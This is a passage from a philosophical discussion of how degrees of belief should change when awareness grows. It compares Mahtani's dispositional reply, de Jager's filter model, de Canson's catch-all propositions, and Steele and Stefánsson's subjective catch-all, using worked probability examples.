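Bradley holds that people can form attitudes only towards propositions they are aware of, which would make the third premise true even for Walt. Mahtani disagrees. Suppose you are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and wonder which of them it is. You run the kitchen tap, which disrupts the shower, and the singer shouts to the landlord that he should respect the rights of his two tenants. Until then, it had not occurred to you that there might be another tenant. You will be mildly surprised if this is your first visit and the place looks communal, but astonished if you have often stayed there and took it to be a cosy flat for two. Mahtani argues that this difference must come from an attitude you already had towards the proposition that there was another tenant.

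A second pair of cases supports the same conclusion. If you thought the landlord and Bob were equally likely to be the singer, and the idea of another tenant merely occurs to you, you should then think the singer is more likely to be a tenant than the landlord. In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. If it occurs to you that some coins show Stonehenge, you should still give heads and tails a probability of one half each. Your initial probabilities had exactly the same structure in both cases, so they cannot explain why only the first case calls for a change.

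The filter can reproduce both results, but the coin requires some care. For the shower, the background probabilities could be 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for another tenant. Leaving out the other tenant gives one half each, as it should. If we treat the coin the same way, with 0.5 for heads, 0.4 for a lion and 0.1 for Stonehenge, leaving out Stonehenge gives heads a probability of 5/9. You would have thought a fair coin biased until you remembered Stonehenge. The solution is to separate the coin's design from how it lands:

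| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lion design | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Stonehenge design | 0.1 | 0.1 |

You are then assuming that the coin has the lion design, and heads has a probability of one half both before and after you drop it. So the modeller has to identify what you were assuming, as well as recording in the background model what you would believe on reflection.

Reading the background as a set of dispositions raises the question of which ones count. Before Pat speaks, Walt is disposed to ignore the car, but also to take it seriously if someone offers him a bet on it. The filter represents the first disposition in the entertained set and the second in P. But Mahtani points out that bringing a belief to mind can change it, as when someone in therapy becomes conscious of a deeply held belief and dismisses it. The attitude a person had all along may therefore differ from the one she has on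 reflection.

None of this applies to the doctor, who would not understand a bet on the new disease. Mahtani claims only that people have prior attitudes in the cases Bradley discusses, such as not knowing that a bus goes to a town one has never visited. She sets aside radically new concepts in a footnote, but those are the cases that make the third premise plausible.

### Restricting the model or leaving beliefs open

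One could restrict the filter to inattention. De Jager nearly does this, since the dissertation is mainly about people who understand a concept but have not thought to apply it. The restriction excludes the same cases as the dispositional reply, and the boundary between inattention and lacking a concept is hard to draw. Steele and Stefánsson count someone as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By that test, absent-mindedness and missing concepts both count as limited awareness, and they think the line between the two is far from sharp.

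One of their examples, based on a case from Australia in the 1920s, falls somewhere in the middle. A conservationist is deciding whether to release a moth to control prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but not whether it might become a pest and eat native plants. She has all the concepts she needs, so asking her about this possibility would be enough to make her consider it. But she may know too little ecology to have a settled disposition about how likely it is.

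Another reply is to leave the new beliefs open, as the first part of de Jager's dissertation does. When the agent becomes aware of something new, she has to make up her mind about it. This avoids the first premise as long as we consider the agent at a single moment.

To model the change itself, though, de Jager adds the ranking of states by normality and the function f, which sets the agent's beliefs about new states. Together they make up the agent's "personality", which never changes. Once the modeller has chosen a personality, it determines in advance what the doctor will believe about the new disease, so the objection applies again. To keep her beliefs open, the modeller would have to specify only constraints on f and allow every function that satisfies them. But de Jager's constraint allows both a doctor who accepts every new possibility and one who rejects them all, so the model would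 then no longer predict that Walt runs to the car.

Losing that prediction may be acceptable where no fact supports it. Pettigrew writes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that epistemologists have no satisfactory account of when and how becoming aware of new possibilities should change a person's degrees of belief. Reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the old ratios, was an attempt to give such an account.

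### Catch-all propositions

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson takes a different approach, which needs no detailed background beliefs. Someone has given you a wrapped book. You wonder whether it is a novel or a collection of poems, and you have never heard of short stories. Your awareness could grow in three ways:

- You wonder whether the book is a hardback or a paperback, which divides both of your possibilities.
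- You realise that poems can be in prose or in verse, which divides only one of them.
- You learn that there are short stories, which seem to lie outside both.

De Canson argues that the third change is also a division. In orthodox Bayesianism, anyone who has a degree of belief in a proposition also has one in its negation, so if you have a degree of belief in "it is a novel or poems", you also have one in "it is something else". Philosophers call the latter a catch-all proposition. Learning about short stories divides "something else" into "short stories" and "something else again". De Canson can therefore treat all awareness growth as drawing finer distinctions.

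The usual objection is that nobody could assign a sensible probability to a catch-all, because if you don't know what the proposition covers, you can't tell how your evidence bears on it. De Canson replies that you can still know a good deal about it. If the friend who gave you the book loves experimental literature, the book may well be something other than a novel or poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has reason to expect that nobody has formulated the right theory yet. The same difficulty can also arise with hypotheses that are named. If a physicist tells you that the two candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, you may understand neither of them any better than "something else".

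De Canson also insists that the catch-all describes the agent as she is now. If modellers included it only to represent a later change, it would be an artefact of the model. The filter's detailed probabilities for undiscovered diseases are open to this criticism. The doctor, however, can have a degree of belief, perhaps 0.2, in "none of the diseases I know". When someone describes the new disease, she divides the 0.2 between it and whatever else there may be. De Canson's account does not specify how she divides it, and nothing about her in 1940 has to determine this.

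It also describes Walt's search reasonably well. Suppose he initially assigns probability 0.32 to each of his three places and 0.04 to "somewhere else". If he trusts his search, after three failures he is certain the keys are somewhere else but has no idea where. In the filter, his belief set was empty at this point.

But this works only if "somewhere else" starts with a positive probability. If Walt gave it zero, every place it covers would also have zero, and mentioning the car would not change that. De Canson's account also does not fit someone who is convinced that novels and poems are the only kinds of book there could be. De Canson says that this person does not give "something else" a probability of zero, because they do not entertain it at all. They have mistaken a contingent claim for a necessary one, and de Canson treats this as part of a general problem for Bayesianism, which requires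 people to recognise every necessary truth. The filter can represent this person, because the entertained set can leave out the other kinds of book.

### An agent who suspects the list is incomplete

Steele and Stefánsson start from a puzzle about expecting one's own awareness to grow. An agent can predict that she will become aware of a new possibility, but not which one, since she would then already be aware of it. They discuss solar radiation management, a technique that could reduce climate change. Even its proponents admit that scientists cannot yet predict the consequences of using it worldwide.

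Steele and Stefánsson define the space of possibilities relative to the propositions a person is aware of. They do not adopt de Canson's catch-all for everyone, and consider adding a "subjective catch-all" only for people who expect their awareness to grow. This subjective catch-all does not stand for every logical possibility beyond what the person has in mind. In the abstract of a talk based on this joint work, Stefánsson says that there are hardly any general rules for how a rational person must respond when her awareness grows, but that the rules for how she can expect herself to respond are surprisingly strict. Steele and Stefánsson defend one of the rules about expected responses with a Dutch book argument, an argument that anyone who breaks the rule would accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

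A model with one fixed background can represent some suspicions of this kind. If Walt entertains a state in which "pocket", "nail" and "phone" are all false, he can suspect, and say in his own vocabulary, that the keys are in none of his three places. The doctor can likewise suspect that none of the diseases she knows is the right one.

The conservationist's suspicion is harder to represent. She is considering two states, one where the moth eats the cactus and one where it does not. These cover every case, so "neither of these" is a contradiction and has probability zero. She has overlooked a distinction within each state, between a moth that leaves native plants alone and one that eats them. To suspect that she has overlooked something, she needs a thought about her own awareness, such as "releasing the moth will have some effect I have not considered". Halpern and Rêgo's quantified logic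 can express that thought, with an arbitrary label for the unknown effect.

The background can still be fixed, and she may even have evidence about how likely such an effect is. The moth did eradicate the cactus, but other animals that Australians introduced to control pests turned out badly.

Representing what the agent discovers is harder, because the label must then stand for something definite, such as damage to native plants, and the modeller has to know what that is. With hindsight, we can do this for the conservationist. For solar radiation management, we can include a state with an unforeseen side effect and give it a probability, but we cannot yet write down the state in which somebody finds out what the side effect is.
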